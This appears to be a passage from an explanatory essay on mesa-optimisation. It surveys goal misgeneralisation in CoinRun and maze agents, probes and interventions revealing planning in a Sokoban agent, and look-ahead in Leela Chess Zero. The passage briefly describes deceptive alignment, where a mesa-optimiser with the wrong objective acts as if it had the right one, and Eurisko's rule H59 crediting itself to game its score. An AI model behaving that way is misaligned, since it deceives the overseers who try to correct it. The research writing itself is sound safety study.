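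This problem differs from a badly chosen meta-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between what the programmers want and the base objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Eurisko's rule H59, which recorded itself as a source of other rules' discoveries, is an example of the outer problem. The Worth score was at fault, so a better score would have helped. In the maze with blue doors, the reward is correct, and the agent that goes to red objects earns little of it. That agent needs training tasks in which some doors aren't red.

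Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture that a sufficiently capable mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective could learn to act as if it had the right one. They call this deceptive alignment.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experiment on wrong goals uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels. In each one, the agent started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

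Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one it was trained for.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a different way of scoring. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the trained agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind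 it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI. It used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals, and a person chose one. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time.

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation also fell sharply when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. This is striking because the incentive to look for the coin was so small. Suppose an agent that always goes right finds a misplaced coin 55 per cent of the time and an agent that looks for coins always finds it. With 2 per cent of coins misplaced, the first agent earns only 0.9 per cent less reward. With none misplaced, both agents earn the same, so longer training on such levels gives the first agent no incentive to change.

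*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level also found coins everywhere else. Training in mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

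It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's training history can predict which goal it will pursue in a new setting, using simple agents that learn to seek one object or two in turn.

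CoinRun shows that a wrong goal can carry over to new levels, but not that the agent performs any search. A rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behaviour without comparing any plans. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

Their formal definition also considers only behaviour. A policy misgeneralises if its test reward is low and, on average over its sequences of moves τ,

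$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of those moves if an agent with some unknown reward produced them, and the right side is their probability if a device did, meaning a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. In a small grid world, this test correctly separated a path to the wrong goal from aimless wandering. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify how low the reward has to be.

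### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in this work, DRC, is a recurrent network that runs several rounds of computation before each move. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Even so, it solves more levels when given extra rounds of computation before its first move, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

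Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted an agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or that the agent never would. Another predicted the direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board, so the activations already encoded much of what the agent was going to do.

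Bush and colleagues displayed these predictions for every square and found that they formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like the blocked routes, so the evaluation condition has weaker support than the other two.

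Probes can pick up information that the network stores but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plans directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the direction to take. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

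| Layer changed | Agent's route, from probes | Agent's route, random | Box's route, from probes | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. This is good evidence that the plans guide its actions, although the random results varied widely.

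Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a similar network to find out how it plans. They found 59 groups of activations, which they call path channels, that store which direction the agent or a box will move from each square. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

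The weights between path channels extend a route by one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, the same weights carry a negative signal back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other trained networks. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

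They also found that the earlier probes gave some weight to activations that merely accompanied a plan. Attempts to change the agent's next move succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time when made through the channels for its own movement, compared with 20.7 per cent when made through a probe.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. They also find a small difference between its objective and its reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the path channels contain no measure of a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box with a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless, since the agent still puts the boxes on the targets. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned a wrong goal but showed no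 evidence of search, the Sokoban agent does something like a search and has a nearly correct goal.

### When heuristics overrule the search

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional tree search. Researchers have studied the network on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one, but did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this depends heavily on the position. The network had a search to imitate, because it was trained to predict the share of the tree search spent on each move.

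The network can find a solution this way and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move each layer of the network would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was different. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and nearly nine in ten of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

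In Leela's network, habits learned from typical positions can override a line of play that the network has already computed. Knowing the objective of its look-ahead would therefore not be enough to predict its moves, which complicates Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a mesa-optimiser's own objective determines its behaviour.

It also supports critics who think a bundle of heuristics explains most of what these networks do. They could say the same of the Sokoban agent, arguing that each of its weights applies a local rule, such as "if a box is going right here, continue right on the next square", and that "search" is just a name for the combined effect. A large enough set of rules can fit any behaviour that researchers observe.

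The best reply is that the search account predicted the results of new interventions. It implied that changing a few squares would redirect a whole route, and that strengthening the rules for extending routes would help on a much larger board. A list of unrelated habits gives no reason to expect either result. But both descriptions can be true, because every search program consists of simple local steps. Networks may also combine search with habits, as Leela's does, and the proportion can vary.

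### Would gradient descent build a search?

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training often produces search. Engineers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, so it is more efficient to do the work in training and store the results as heuristics. A network also has limited computation for each output. Finally, gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may give no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues raise all of these points, and they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

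The Sokoban agent shows that each of these obstacles can be overcome. Training also seems able to build this kind of search gradually, since a rule that extends a route by one square might help even before the network can compare routes. During training, the agent's plans became readable at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) addresses the same question theoretically for transformers. It describes a transformer with k layers that carries out depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can and then backs up. The transformer can look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight. Gradient-based training can reach this solution, but the proof assumes carefully chosen training data that spell out the reasoning steps.

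Conditions were favourable in Sokoban too. The network's activations form a grid that matches the board, the network runs several rounds of computation for each move, and players who don't plan do badly at the puzzles. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning with a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

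### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues also concede that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, so researchers can agree about what a network does but disagree about whether it is a mesa-optimiser. The Sokoban agent is a borderline case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It compares routes, but its preference for short ones comes from how the routes grow, not from an explicitly represented score. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues applied the term "mesa-optimiser" to transformers that perform linear regression in context. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this isn't the behaviour of an agent. Langosco and colleagues chose the term "goal misgeneralisation" partly so that their claims would not depend on a notion of optimisation.

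The same problem arose in 2020, when researchers discussed remarks by Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and one of Wang's co-authors. He had described how their recurrent networks develop a second learning algorithm that nobody designed. Some AI safety researchers took this as a sign that mesa-optimisation was already happening.

One sceptic in the online discussion replied that the result was unsurprising. An agent facing two slot machines has to look at earlier payouts to choose well, just as an agent playing Pong has to look at the ball. People call the first "learning" only because researchers had already published learning algorithms for slot machines. On this view, the result was almost no evidence that networks learn to search.

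The earlier example with machines A and B supports the sceptic on that point. A short table could list the best choice for every situation, so the network doesn't have to compare plans.

Others thought the result mattered even if it was predictable. They pointed out that reinforcement learning can adjust the weights only after the agent has acted, so if a good action depends on working something out from the current situation, the network has to do that itself. One participant argued that predicting text also requires this, because the model has to infer from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Another answered that responding to new information doesn't have to involve a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network, and suggested that everyone stop using the word "learning".

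By the end, the disagreement was largely about what the participants had expected beforehand. One had thought inner misalignment was unlikely, but the discussion persuaded this person that it was probable, because there is a continuous range from simple reactions to general learning algorithms, with no obvious point at which training would stop. The sceptic already believed that any intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would have to learn as it acts, and so found nothing new in Botvinick's remarks.
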